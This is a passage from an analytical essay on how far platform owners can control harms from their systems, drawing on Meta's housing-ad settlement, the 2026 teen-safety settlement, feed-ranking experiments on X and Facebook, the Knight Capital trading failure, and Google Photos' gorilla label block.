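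A measure can also have little effect because the owner applied it weakly. In February 2021 Facebook said it would show people less political content, and *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) estimates that the change cut the number of political posts by only 0.4% to 0.6%. The emergency measures a few months earlier suggest that the company could have adjusted the same systems much more.

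For many harms, nobody tried any measure. After the 2020 election, Samidh Chakrabarti, who led Facebook's civic integrity team, proposed a group to study the flood of posts denying the result. By his account, Guy Rosen, the vice-president in charge of integrity, refused because even studying the problem would "create momentum and expectation for action".

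## Changes forced by courts or tried by outside researchers

Meta and YouTube chose when to switch their measures on and off, so it is hard to separate what they could do from what they wanted to do. This is easier when the change comes from outside. A court can order a company to alter its software, and a researcher can alter what a volunteer sees without asking the company. If a harm falls after a court makes a reluctant owner act, the owner could have reduced it earlier by accepting some finite loss. If the harm stays the same, the owner may have done the minimum, or the part of the system that changed may never have caused the harm.

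### Housing advertisements

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, which bans housing discrimination. Advertisers choose who is eligible to see an advertisement, but Meta's software decides which of those people see it, partly by predicting who will respond. The government alleged that these predictions relied in part on characteristics such as race and sex, so the people who saw a housing advertisement could differ sharply from those who were eligible. Outside researchers had already found that delivery was skewed even when the advertiser had chosen a neutral audience.

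The court approved a settlement within a week. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)* gives the civil penalty as $115,054, the most that the Act then allowed. Meta took in that much about every 22 seconds in 2024, so the fine can't explain why it changed its software. A better explanation is that Meta wanted to avoid losing at trial and then having a judge supervise its advertising business on terms it had not negotiated.

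Meta stopped using a tool called Special Ad Audience for housing advertisements. The tool found people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. Meta also agreed to build a new system to correct the skew, and by January 2023 it had built the system and agreed targets for it with the government.

### How the Variance Reduction System works

The new system compares two groups of people. The first is the eligible audience, meaning everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any advertisement on Meta in the past 30 days. The second is the audience that the advertisement actually reached. "Variance" here has a special meaning, which Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, set out as a formula:

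variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

If men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience but men receive 40% of the views, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. This is roughly the share of views that would have to move from one group to another for the actual audience to match the eligible one. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and postal code.

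To reduce the variance, the system intervenes in the auction that decides which advertisement a person sees. Each advertisement gets a total value:

total value = bid × estimated chance of a response + quality score

The Variance Reduction System raises or lowers an advertisement's bid by multiplying it by a number. Suppose a housing advertisement has a bid of 2, a 3% estimated chance of a response and a quality score of 0.02. Its total value is 2 × 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.08, so it loses to a rival worth 0.09. If the system raises the bid by half, the total becomes 0.11 and the housing advertisement wins. The system measures the variance periodically while an advertisement runs, then adjusts bids up for some viewers and down for others. The model that chooses the direction uses a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest measurement of the variance, and does not receive any individual's race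 or sex.

The settlement set targets for the share of housing advertisements that had to stay within a given variance. Meta reports on these targets every four months.

| Variance allowed | Advertisements with at least 300 views | Advertisements with at least 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, up to 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, up to 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, up to 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
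| Estimated race, up to 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

The consulting firm Guidehouse checked compliance and published five reports between June 2023 and October 2024. According to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), the first report verified that the system had met the agreed standards. Meta paid for the work, and Guidehouse only recalculated the variance from totals Meta supplied. Imana and colleagues point out that the firm ran no advertisements of its own and had little means of confirming Meta's totals.

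### The same advertisement with and without the correction

Imana and colleagues bought each of their own advertisements twice, with the same picture, budget and kind of audience, and declared only one copy to be a housing advertisement, which switches on the correction. None of the advertisements was really for housing, because Meta may reject a housing advertisement that the buyer has not declared. The researchers chose subjects likely to produce a skew, such as a hair product associated with Black women, golf, and courses at two universities. They spent $20 on each copy over 24 hours, and measured race in half of the 36 pairs and sex in the other half.

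In all 18 pairs, the variance by race was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it. In 15 of them, the corrected variance was below 5%. The variance by sex needed little correction, since it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 uncorrected copies.

The size of this improvement depends on an estimate. The researchers could not see the true eligible audience, so they used the average audience of the corrected advertisements as their benchmark. This makes the system look better, because corrected advertisements will tend to be close to their own average. The uncorrected copies were still far from that average in every pair, so the correction clearly changed delivery. But outsiders can't use this method to check whether the corrected audience exactly matched the eligible one.

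Advertisements for jobs and credit gave the most useful result for telling what Meta can do from what it is willing to do. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to these advertisements, with no court-ordered targets. The researchers declared the hair-product advertisement first as housing, then as employment and as credit. Black users made up 43–44% of its audience when it ran as housing, 55–60% when it ran as a job or credit advertisement, and 60–65% with no correction at all. Meta describes the system as the same in all three cases, yet it worked well only where a court was supervising the result. The researchers tested only one advertisement on three audiences, so the result can't establish how Meta treats job and credit advertisements generally. But a technical limit seems an unlikely explanation, because the software had corrected the same picture on the same site when it ran as housing.

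The corrected copies also reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12.02% more. Advertisers paid the extra cost, not Meta. In four of six closer comparisons, both groups saw less of the advertisement. Imana and colleagues tested a simpler method, splitting the advertiser's budget between groups, and found that it reached more people in every group for less money than Meta's system. An outsider who estimated the cost of control from Meta's system would therefore have overestimated it, because Meta had not chosen the cheapest method and had little reason to look for one while its customers were paying.

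The terms left other gaps. The targets count views rather than people, so an advertisement shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have no variance. The targets also count every advertisement equally, although a few large campaigns account for most views. Using public data on political advertising, Imana and colleagues calculated that a company allowed to exclude 19% of its advertisements could choose the largest ones and leave 78.9% of all views uncorrected. They did not claim that Meta had done so.

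Court oversight ran until 27 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. Repeating the paired test now could show whether Meta still corrects housing advertisements without that oversight. This would be close to a reversal test, in which an intervention is removed to see whether its effect lasts.

### The verdicts of March 2026

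In the housing case, the government could define the skew as a number. Lawsuits over harm to children are harder because the parties disagree about whether the companies' design choices cause the harm.

On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for enabling child exploitation on its platforms. This case was separate from the one over misleading statements that ended in the $25 billion penalty. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their products and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said that they had harmed her. Hers was the first of thousands of similar claims to reach trial. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* reports that the companies had avoided a second verdict on such a claim up to the end of October, when Meta settled with another plaintiff after jury selection had begun.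 The settlement left Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as the only remaining defendant in that trial.

In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Mike Masnick argues against reading the verdicts as proof that design itself causes harm. Section 230, a US law, generally prevents people from suing a website over what its users post, so the plaintiffs sued over features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations. Masnick asks readers to imagine an Instagram that has all of these features but shows only videos of paint drying. He argues that nobody would be addicted to it, so the features do nothing without the content and courts cannot treat design as a separate cause. He dislikes Meta, but fears that the same theory would expose every small forum that sorts its posts to lawsuits.

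Masnick's thought experiment shows that harmful design needs attractive content, which few people would dispute, but not how much the design adds. Suppose a teenager watches the same videos for 40 minutes a night without autoplay and for two hours with it. The videos are necessary in both cases, but autoplay causes the extra 80 minutes. Masnick's argument is stronger if he means only that a verdict can't measure that difference. The Los Angeles jury heard about one person's adolescence, and nobody could run it again with autoplay switched off. Whatever its legal merits, the verdict is weak evidence about what a different design would have achieved. It did increase the financial risk of keeping the design, since thousands of other plaintiffs were waiting.

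### The settlement of August 2026

Four states, acting for a larger group, went to trial against Meta in Oakland, California, on 18 August, accusing it of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children and hiding what it knew about the risks. On 26 August Meta settled with the attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and the judge approved the deal within hours. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It will pay about $12 billion over ten years, and roughly $5 billion more if its rivals accept similar obligations.

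The table gives the main terms for users under 18 in the participating states, and their position in early December 2026.

| Term | First phase | If rivals join | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily limit, which only a parent can lift | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | One hour | Due in 2027 |
| Night block, which only a parent can lift | Midnight to 6am | 10pm to 7am | Due in 2027 |
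| Feed without personalised recommendations | Teenager can choose it; a parent can require it | No change | Arriving this month |
| Prompts about time spent | Every 15 minutes of continuous use, and at 60 and 90 minutes | No change | Arriving this month |
| Counts of likes and reactions | Hidden by default | No change | Due in 2027 |

The judgment has therefore been legally in effect since 27 August, but it has affected few teenagers so far. Infobae's *Instagram dejará que los adolescentes desactiven el algoritmo* (2026) reported on 3 December that Instagram was about to introduce the feed option and the prompts, and put the general deadline for compliance at about 27 February 2027. Nobody knows yet how the time limit or the night block affects teenagers' behaviour. The other terms depend on Meta's software for spotting teenagers who claim to be adults. CNA's *Meta expands AI age checks for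 Instagram teens as lawsuits mount* reported in November that Meta was now applying this software worldwide.

Meta and a committee of the states will together choose an outside auditor to check the work for five years. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) says the auditor will have access to raw data, staff and internal messages. That is far more access than Guidehouse had in the housing case. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. The public will probably see only summaries. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a group of people who work on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would have to treat the full reports as confidential.

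The settlement is already good evidence that Meta controls the features it covers. A company that didn't know how to close an app to teenagers at midnight would be foolish to promise a federal court that it would do so for years, with auditors checking. Meta also needs only months to comply. It could have made the changes before the trial, but the trial gave it a stronger reason to.

That cost was large in absolute terms but modest for Meta. The guaranteed payments are about $1.2 billion a year. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports a net profit of around $16 billion in the latest quarter. At that rate, the payments would take about 2% of annual profit. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR that the sum was "hardly a body blow". But Meta was paying to avoid weeks of testimony from its own executives and a verdict that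 might have been much worse, so the settlement doesn't show how much it stood to lose.

"Forced" is also slightly too strong. Daphne Keller, a lawyer who studies platform regulation, notes that the US constitution's protection of free speech prevents states from imposing many such rules by law. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) describes the private agreements as an apparent way round that obstacle. Kentucky's attorney general similarly boasted that the settlement secured a chronological feed after a court had declined to order one. Because Meta had to agree to every term, the settlement probably doesn't restrict the features the company most wanted to keep. Infinite scroll remains, and so do personalised recommendations for any teenager who doesn't switch them off. These may be the features that matter most to Meta's revenue, though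 outsiders can't tell which terms the states asked for and failed to get.

### Does competition tie a single owner's hands?

Meta says it made the terms conditional because it cannot solve the problem alone. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), it argues that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another", and calls on YouTube and TikTok to adopt the same measures.

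In the model of the owner's decision, competition raises c, the cost of control. Suppose a night block would cost a company $1 billion a year if every app adopted one, but $3 billion if it acted alone, because some teenagers would leave for good. If doing nothing costs the company $2 billion, it will adopt the block only if the others do. The test for such a company is whether it would adopt the block if a regulator required every app to do so.

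The settlement is less informative than it seems, although its terms resemble that test. If YouTube and TikTok each adopt a one-hour limit, a night block and age checks, and each pay a sum matching Meta's conditional payment, Meta must pay about $5 billion more and accept tighter limits itself. Meta is still urging them to join, which, taken at face value, means it values equal treatment more than $5 billion and an hour of each teenager's daily use.

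Other explanations are less flattering to Meta. It would gain from loading billions of dollars in costs onto its competitors whether or not their absence had held it back. Keller writes that she can find no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose particular rules on its rivals. Meta may also have thought the conditions unlikely to be met, in which case it risked little by making the promise. According to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, the judge doubted that the extra payments would ever come due, because the rivals were not parties to the case. The states replied that they had lawsuits pending against those companies and laws in preparation.

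So far the rivals have refused. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, told CNN that his platform was very different from Meta's and already had its own protections, as Yeni Şafak's *YouTube CEO rejects Meta's multistate child safety settlement* reports. TikTok made a separate deal with Alabama a month after Meta's settlement. Keller finds TikTok's product commitments weaker than Meta's, although some of the wording is identical. Alabama receives $116.2 million at once and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with TikTok, so it has a reason to recommend the weaker terms to them.

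Data on how teenagers use their phones support part of Meta's argument. Dimitri Christakis of Seattle Children's Hospital and colleagues analysed the phones of 1,803 young Android users between November 2020 and August 2025 and published the results in the medical journal *JAMA*. As naTemat's *Meta ma odciąć nastolatkom Instagram w nocy. Badacze już wiedzą, dokąd uciekną* reports, Facebook and Instagram together took up only about a fifth of their daily time on social media. A two-hour limit would affect 7.7% of teenagers if it covered only Meta's apps, and 63.1% if it also covered Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. These estimates use behaviour from before the rules existed, so they can't show whether teenagers would switch apps. Christakis has also served as an expert witness in litigation over social media.

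These figures show that Meta can't do much about teenagers' total screen time by itself. They give little support to the idea that competition prevented Meta from limiting its own apps. A limit that affects 7.7% of teenagers can't drive many of them to TikTok, so on this evidence Meta had little to lose from it. The night block is a stronger test, since the researchers estimate that it would affect 77.8% of teenagers who use Meta's apps, and Meta agreed to that without its rivals too. Competition seems to have affected how strict a limit Meta would accept (midnight rather than 10pm, two hours rather than one) more than whether it would accept limits at all. Phone data from after February 2027 should show whether teenagers on Instagram go to sleep at midnight or switch to TikTok.

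### Reordering X from a browser

Court cases show whether a company could change a feature. To learn whether the change would reduce a harm, someone has to apply it to some people and not others. Outside researchers seldom have access to a platform's ranking software, but they can change a feed after it reaches a user's computer.

Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered X users' feeds in an experiment published in *Science* in November 2025. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed as it loaded, sent the posts to a language model and reordered them before they appeared. The model checked each post for eight signs of hostility between parties or contempt for democracy, such as support for partisan violence, and flagged those that showed at least four. X took no part in the study and could not have vetoed it.

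The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, with 1,256 volunteers in two parallel trials. For the treated groups, the extension moved flagged posts down in one trial (727 people) and up in the other (529 people). Participants then rated how warmly they felt towards the other party from 0 to 100. People who saw fewer flagged posts became about 2.1 points warmer than the comparison group, and those who saw more became about 2.5 points colder. The researchers compared this with roughly three years of the long-term change in how Americans feel about the other party.

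Two points is a small effect, and the experiment didn't show how long it would last or whether it would grow over a year. It also covered only people who read X on a computer. But the trials moved feelings in both directions by similar amounts, which is hard to attribute to chance, and they changed only one thing about X. Ranking therefore causes some partisan hostility. X could make the same change more thoroughly than an outside university team, so it tolerates that part of the harm to the extent that it could bear the consequences of the change.

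### What people click on and what they say they want

Owners often defend engagement ranking by saying that it gives people what they want. Smitha Milli and colleagues tested this claim on Twitter (now X) in a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. Over about two weeks in February 2023, 806 users installed an extension that collected the first ten posts the engagement algorithm had chosen for them and the first ten they would have seen in chronological order from accounts they followed. The users then rated the posts but did not use either feed for any length of time, so the study measures immediate reactions.

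Among the political posts, 62% of those the algorithm chose expressed anger and 46% attacked the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users said these posts made them feel worse about their political opponents. They rated the algorithm's choices 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, but its political choices 0.18 lower. Both differences are small by the usual rule of thumb, which treats 0.2 standard deviations as a small effect.

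The researchers also found that a feed ranked by users' stated preferences would contain less anger and hostility, but it may also have favoured posts from the user's own side. An owner could build such a feed, since asking users to rate posts is simple. It would then have to decide whether to accept a calmer feed in which people hear less from their opponents. That choice is partly about values, and claiming that the algorithm can't be controlled hides it.

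### A chronological feed for three months

The largest of these experiments had Meta's cooperation. Andrew Guess and colleagues (*Science*, 2023) randomly assigned 23,391 consenting Facebook users and 21,373 consenting Instagram users to either the ordinary ranked feed or a chronological one from late September to late December 2020. Bagchi and colleagues criticised the comparison group because Facebook introduced its emergency election measures during the experiment.

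On Facebook, the chronological feed increased political content by 15.2% and content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%, but reduced uncivil content. People in the chronological group spent about a fifth less time on Facebook than people in the ranked group (37% more than the average US user, compared with 73% more). On Instagram, they spent about a tenth less (84% more than the average user, compared with 107% more).

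After three months, the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in how polarised people were on issues, how they felt about the other party or how much they knew about politics. With samples this big, a large effect would probably have shown up.

The result suggests that a chronological feed is a poor remedy for polarisation. It would have cut these users' time on Facebook by about a fifth and exposed them to more unreliable sources, without changing their opinions. Refusing to adopt it for that purpose would not be fair grounds for accusing an owner of tolerating polarisation. The same feed looks more promising against compulsive use, since time spent did fall. The states had that harm in mind when they obtained a chronological option for teenagers, although Guess and colleagues studied adults and gave them no choice of feed.

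### When the algorithm is not the cause

Guess and colleagues' result fits neither of the usual explanations for a lasting harm, that the owner tolerates it or that the owner can't control it. Both apply only to harms the system causes. If changing the system hardly changes the harm, the harm may come mostly from somewhere else, such as cable television, party leaders, or the people a user follows. In that case, an owner who changes the ranking, sees no improvement and declares the problem uncontrollable is mistaken, because the software contributed little to the harm.

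Switching a system off is the clearest way to tell whether a harm is uncontrollable or comes from elsewhere, because only an uncontrollable harm ends with the system. Hunt Allcott and colleagues came close to this test when they paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections, in a study published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. The users' views on policy became somewhat less polarised, but their dislike of the other party did not change significantly. Facebook seems to have contributed to polarisation over policy without being the main source of dislike between parties.

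These experiments change one person's feed while everyone else's stays the same, so they can't detect harm that works through the whole network. European political parties told Facebook they had made their posts more negative because the 2018 ranking change rewarded it. A volunteer with a chronological feed in 2020 would still have read posts politicians had written to suit the algorithm. If the company had changed the ranking for everybody, the parties might have changed their tone, and only the company could run that experiment. Three months may also be too short to undo opinions that people formed over years.

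The result also depends on what replaces the ranked feed. Guess and colleagues compared it with a chronological feed, one of many possible replacements, which happened to contain more political content. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly and found an effect within days. The two results are compatible if ranking has a small influence on hostility and most changes to ranking are too blunt to show it. Surveys around 2020 found that the average American rated their own party about 50 points above the other, so a two-point change removes about 4% of the gap. It is fair to ask X's owner to account for those two points, but not to hold X responsible for the whole gap.

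It is still unclear whether teenagers' anxiety and poor sleep belong in this category. The settlement may produce better evidence because, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Meta has agreed to fund an independent research foundation and share consenting users' data with it. The new limits apply only in participating states, and Florida stayed out of the deal. Unless Meta extends the limits to Florida anyway, researchers could compare teenagers there with those in neighbouring states before and after the limits begin.

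### Controlling a feature and controlling an outcome

An owner sets features directly, such as whether a video plays automatically or a feed is in date order. The outcomes people care about, such as sleep, fair access to housing or trust between parties, also depend on users, rivals and the rest of people's lives. In the experiment by Guess and colleagues, the date-ordered feed clearly reduced time spent but did not measurably change attitudes.

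Meta's earlier voluntary safety tools had the same weakness. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, publicly promoted "Take a Break", a feature that reminded teenagers to close the app. National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* describes an internal document from the Oakland trial showing that 1.8% of teenagers used it. Meta had complete control over the feature but achieved almost nothing with it, partly because teenagers had to turn it on themselves. The settlement's time limit should reach many more people because it is on by default and only a parent can remove it. The chronological feed remains optional unless a parent insists on it, so its use may be closer to that of "Take a Break".

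Owners can present a feature as though it were an outcome, as the states accused Mosseri of doing. They can also excuse a feature they control completely by pointing to an outcome nobody fully controls, such as teenagers' mental health. Courts find features easier to supervise than outcomes, and both the housing targets and the youth settlement consist mostly of features. In the housing case, Meta could meet the target for the mix of viewers even if fewer people saw the advertisements.

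Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified in Oakland, thinks the youth settlement has the same fault. He told Ortutay and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*, that it "allows Meta to define harm", and compared the daily cap to rationing cigarettes to two hours a day. He objects that the recommendations themselves may do the damage, and a teenager who stops after two hours has still seen the same recommendations during that time. Meta has promised to evaluate regularly how often teenagers come across harmful experiences, but it will use its own definition of harm.

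## Failures the owner wanted to end

Meta made money from scam advertising and got more comments from outrage, so it had reasons to leave both alone. Under the cost-and-loss model, a lasting failure is better evidence about the owner's ability to stop it when the owner loses a lot from it. Few such failures are public, and even in these the owner's loss ranges from hundreds of millions of dollars to an amount nobody can measure.

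### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software sent millions of orders that nobody wanted, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The order settled the SEC's case against Knight, which neither admitted nor denied the findings.

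The software, a router called SMARS, split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges until it had filled the original. An old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003, was still on the servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to detect when the original order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. From then on, if activated, Power Peg would send orders without end.

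In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused an order marker that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written rule requiring a check. On 1 August seven servers handled the marked orders correctly, but the marker started Power Peg on the eighth.

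Over about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost an average of more than $10 million a minute.

Knight had a warning before the market opened. From about 8:01am, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. If the whole unwanted position was in that account, it was more than 3,000 times the limit. Knight had never connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. The monitoring screen didn't display limits and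 fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held leftover positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly see where the shares were coming from.

The technology team therefore looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Undoing the latest change is a sensible first response to most software faults, but this made the fault worse because Power Peg began to run on those servers as well.

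The SEC doesn't explain which step stopped the orders. It found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned, and no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The router carried at least about a tenth of Knight's trading, but a business of that size could not have earned the $10 million a minute that Knight was losing. Staff would have disconnected it at once if they had understood what was happening. One of Knight's trading groups already had software that shut down some strategies when their losses passed a limit.

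Knight's controls worked, but nobody knew in time which one to use. The cost-and-loss model omits this delay because it assumes the owner decides immediately. Owners need time to notice a loss, find its cause and choose a remedy, so a costly harm is strong evidence that the owner can't stop it only if it lasts longer than that. Knight lost $460 million in 45 minutes, which is a short time for engineers to trace an unfamiliar fault.

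The SEC had its own reasons to stress missing procedures, because the $12 million penalty came from its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013). That could have influenced its judgment of whether Knight's controls were adequate, but it hardly affects its account of the sequence of events.

### Facebook's ranking fault

In October 2021 engineers at Facebook noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. The feed was supposed to demote posts from accounts that outside fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading false stories. Instead it was promoting them, increasing their views by as much as 30% worldwide. The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks and then came back several times until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

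The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) drew on a leaked internal report of the episode. The article put the bug's duration at six months, although October to 11 March is closer to five. Over the same period, the feed failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. Facebook had just promised, after the invasion of Ukraine, to stop recommending Russian state media.

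According to the internal documents, Facebook's bug dated from 2019 and had no noticeable effect for about two years. Knight's fault had gone unnoticed for seven years. Facebook's bug was also intermittent, with Meta counting five separate episodes, and engineers find it much harder to trace a fault that keeps disappearing.

Meta spokesman Joe Osborne said the episodes matched "small, temporary increases to internal metrics". He also said the bug affected "only a very small number of views" (The Jakarta Post, 2022). The internal report described up to half of all News Feed views as exposed to potential risk. Both could be true if the bug affected half of all views but few of those were of posts Facebook meant to demote. A 30% rise can also be small in absolute terms. For example, if repeat offenders normally accounted for 0.5% of views, the rise would have taken them to 0.65%.

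Facebook was less clearly harmed by its fault than Knight was. People engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, as Zuckerberg wrote in 2018, so the fault may even have raised engagement while it lasted. But advertisers dislike appearing beside such posts, a concern that Search Engine Land's *Facebook confirms ‘massive ranking failure’* raised for marketers. Facebook also rated the fault a level-one incident, one step below the rating it keeps for emergencies such as a global outage. It very probably wanted the fault gone, though perhaps not urgently enough to accept much disruption elsewhere.

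*Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* (Carpenter, 2022) concluded that the company had outgrown its managers. Facebook searched for the bug for five months, which does show that it understood its own feed poorly. But its engineers restored the demotion without shutting down the feed, so regaining control took a finite amount of work. Throughout the period, Facebook could also still delete posts that broke its rules. It could have suspended repeat offenders as a cruder way to limit how many people saw their posts, but The Verge reports no attempt to do so.

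### How much hate speech the software caught

In 2019 a senior engineer at Facebook estimated that its software removed posts accounting for about 2% of views of hate speech. He also wrote that the company "possibly never will have a model that captures even a majority of integrity harms". In March 2021 another team put the share at 3% to 5% for hate speech and 0.6% for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement. These figures come from the Wall Street Journal's October 2021 investigation, the opening of which appears in Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*. The software had trouble recognising racist rants and videos that gunmen had filmed of their own attacks. Researchers spent weeks trying to work out why it confused cockfights with car crashes.

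Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice-president of integrity, replied that the prevalence of hate speech on the platform had fallen by 50%, according to The Verge's *Facebook disputes report that its AI can’t detect hate speech or violence* (2021). Prevalence is the percentage of content views that are of hate speech. Facebook argued that it was the right measure because it reflects what users see, regardless of what happened to the posts.

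The two figures don't conflict. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 views are of hate speech and that the software deletes posts accounting for 2% of those. Facebook then demotes suspicious posts more heavily, and hate speech falls to 5 views in 10,000. Prevalence has halved, but the software may still be deleting posts that account for only 2% of the remaining hate speech views. Rosen's measure is better for judging what users experience, while the removal share is better for judging whether the software can recognise hate speech, which the engineers doubted.

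Prevalence also can't show what caused the fall. ITPro's *Facebook claims AI managed to reduce hate speech by 50%* reports that Facebook credited its technology, but a quieter news cycle or users leaving the worst groups could have caused the same fall.

The 3% to 5% removal share also depends on the confidence threshold Facebook chose, not only on its software's technical ability. Facebook deleted a post only when the software was confident enough that the post broke the rules. Otherwise, Facebook demoted the post and left the account unpunished.

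Around 2019 the company had also cut the time its reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made changes that reduced the number of complaints. According to the Journal, this made the software look better in public statistics. Suppose a company removes 100 posts, 80 that its software found and 20 that users reported. It can advertise that the software found 80%. If it then handles only half as many complaints, it removes 90 posts, and the software's share rises to 89% although the software hasn't improved.

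The Journal's documents indicate that Facebook's software was poor at recognising hate speech and that the company was withdrawing some of the people who could have made up for it.

In July 2020, more than a thousand companies stopped advertising on Facebook in a campaign against hate speech called Stop Hate for Profit. Facebook's revenue from July to September was still 22% higher than a year earlier. It might have grown faster without the boycott, since the pandemic was pushing businesses online. But most of the revenue came from a very large number of smaller advertisers who stayed, so large brands could embarrass Facebook without doing much damage to its income.

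The owner's loss from the boycott was modest, so the small improvement from 2% in 2019 to 3–5% in 2021 is what we would expect from a company that could do more but had no strong reason to. If the boycott had made hate speech expensive, the same improvement would suggest that the company couldn't do more. The two estimates also came from different teams, who may have measured differently.

### Data that Facebook could not trace

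Facebook had also lost some control over users' data because of its earlier decisions. In 2021 privacy engineers on its advertising team wrote a memo about how its systems used personal data, which Motherboard, Vice's technology site, published in April 2022. They wrote that Facebook had built its systems with "open borders", so data from many sources had mixed and spread. They compared this to pouring a bottle of ink into a lake, and asked how anyone could get the ink back into the bottle. They said they lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability", so the company could not confidently promise a regulator that "we will not use X data for Y purpose".

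European law had required that kind of promise since the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. A company must collect personal data for a stated purpose and may not reuse it for an incompatible one. Fines can reach 4% of global revenue, or roughly $4.7 billion on Facebook's 2021 revenue of about $118 billion. Regulators can also order a company to stop processing data in a particular way. Facebook had a lot to lose, but nearly four years after the law took effect, its representatives told Motherboard that it still didn't have technical control over every piece of data.

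That admission went against the company's interest, so it is strong evidence. A spokesman denied that the memo showed the company had broken the law, saying it left out the company's "extensive processes and controls". The representatives mentioned one such control, a flag that stays attached to the data of users who have opted out of its use in advertising.

The engineers were asking for a change in how the company handled data, so they had some reason to describe the problem vividly. A former employee who read the memo for Motherboard called it a damning admission that also gave Facebook legal cover, because the company could plausibly claim not to know what data it held and the problem would cost so much to fix. If he was right, Facebook had less reason to find out what it held.

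Meta's history of repairs still suggests that the difficulty was real. The company says it decided to invest far more in privacy in the summer of 2019, two years before the memo, and describes changes to its people, processes and technical infrastructure. The work was evidently slow. The engineers expected a product called Basic Ads to be ready for Europe by January 2022, but it had not launched when Motherboard published its story. Basic Ads would let users withdraw almost all their data from the advertising systems, instead of tracking what each piece was for. Meta now describes its privacy programme as mature, but that is the company's account of its own work, and it doesn't establish that engineers can trace where user data goes.

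Facebook chose the open design, but by 2021 it couldn't make the promise regulators wanted, at least not within a year or two.

### The label Google Photos removed

Google released its Photos app, which automatically sorted pictures by what was in them, in May 2015. A couple of months later, software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled photographs of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised, stopped the app from applying the label to anything, and said it was working on longer-term fixes.

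The block was still there in January 2018, when Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) tested the app on 40,000 images. Searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" found nothing, and Google confirmed that it blocked those words. Baboons, gibbons and orangutans still turned up. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) repeated the test with 44 images in May 2023. The app no longer found baboons or orangutans, and lemurs were the only primates it recognised. The block had lasted about eight years and seems to have widened.

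Nobody has published a later test of the same words. In June 2026, *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026) reported complaints that the app's new search struggled to find a monkey at the zoo. The new search performed badly on many subjects, so this is only a hint that the old block survives.

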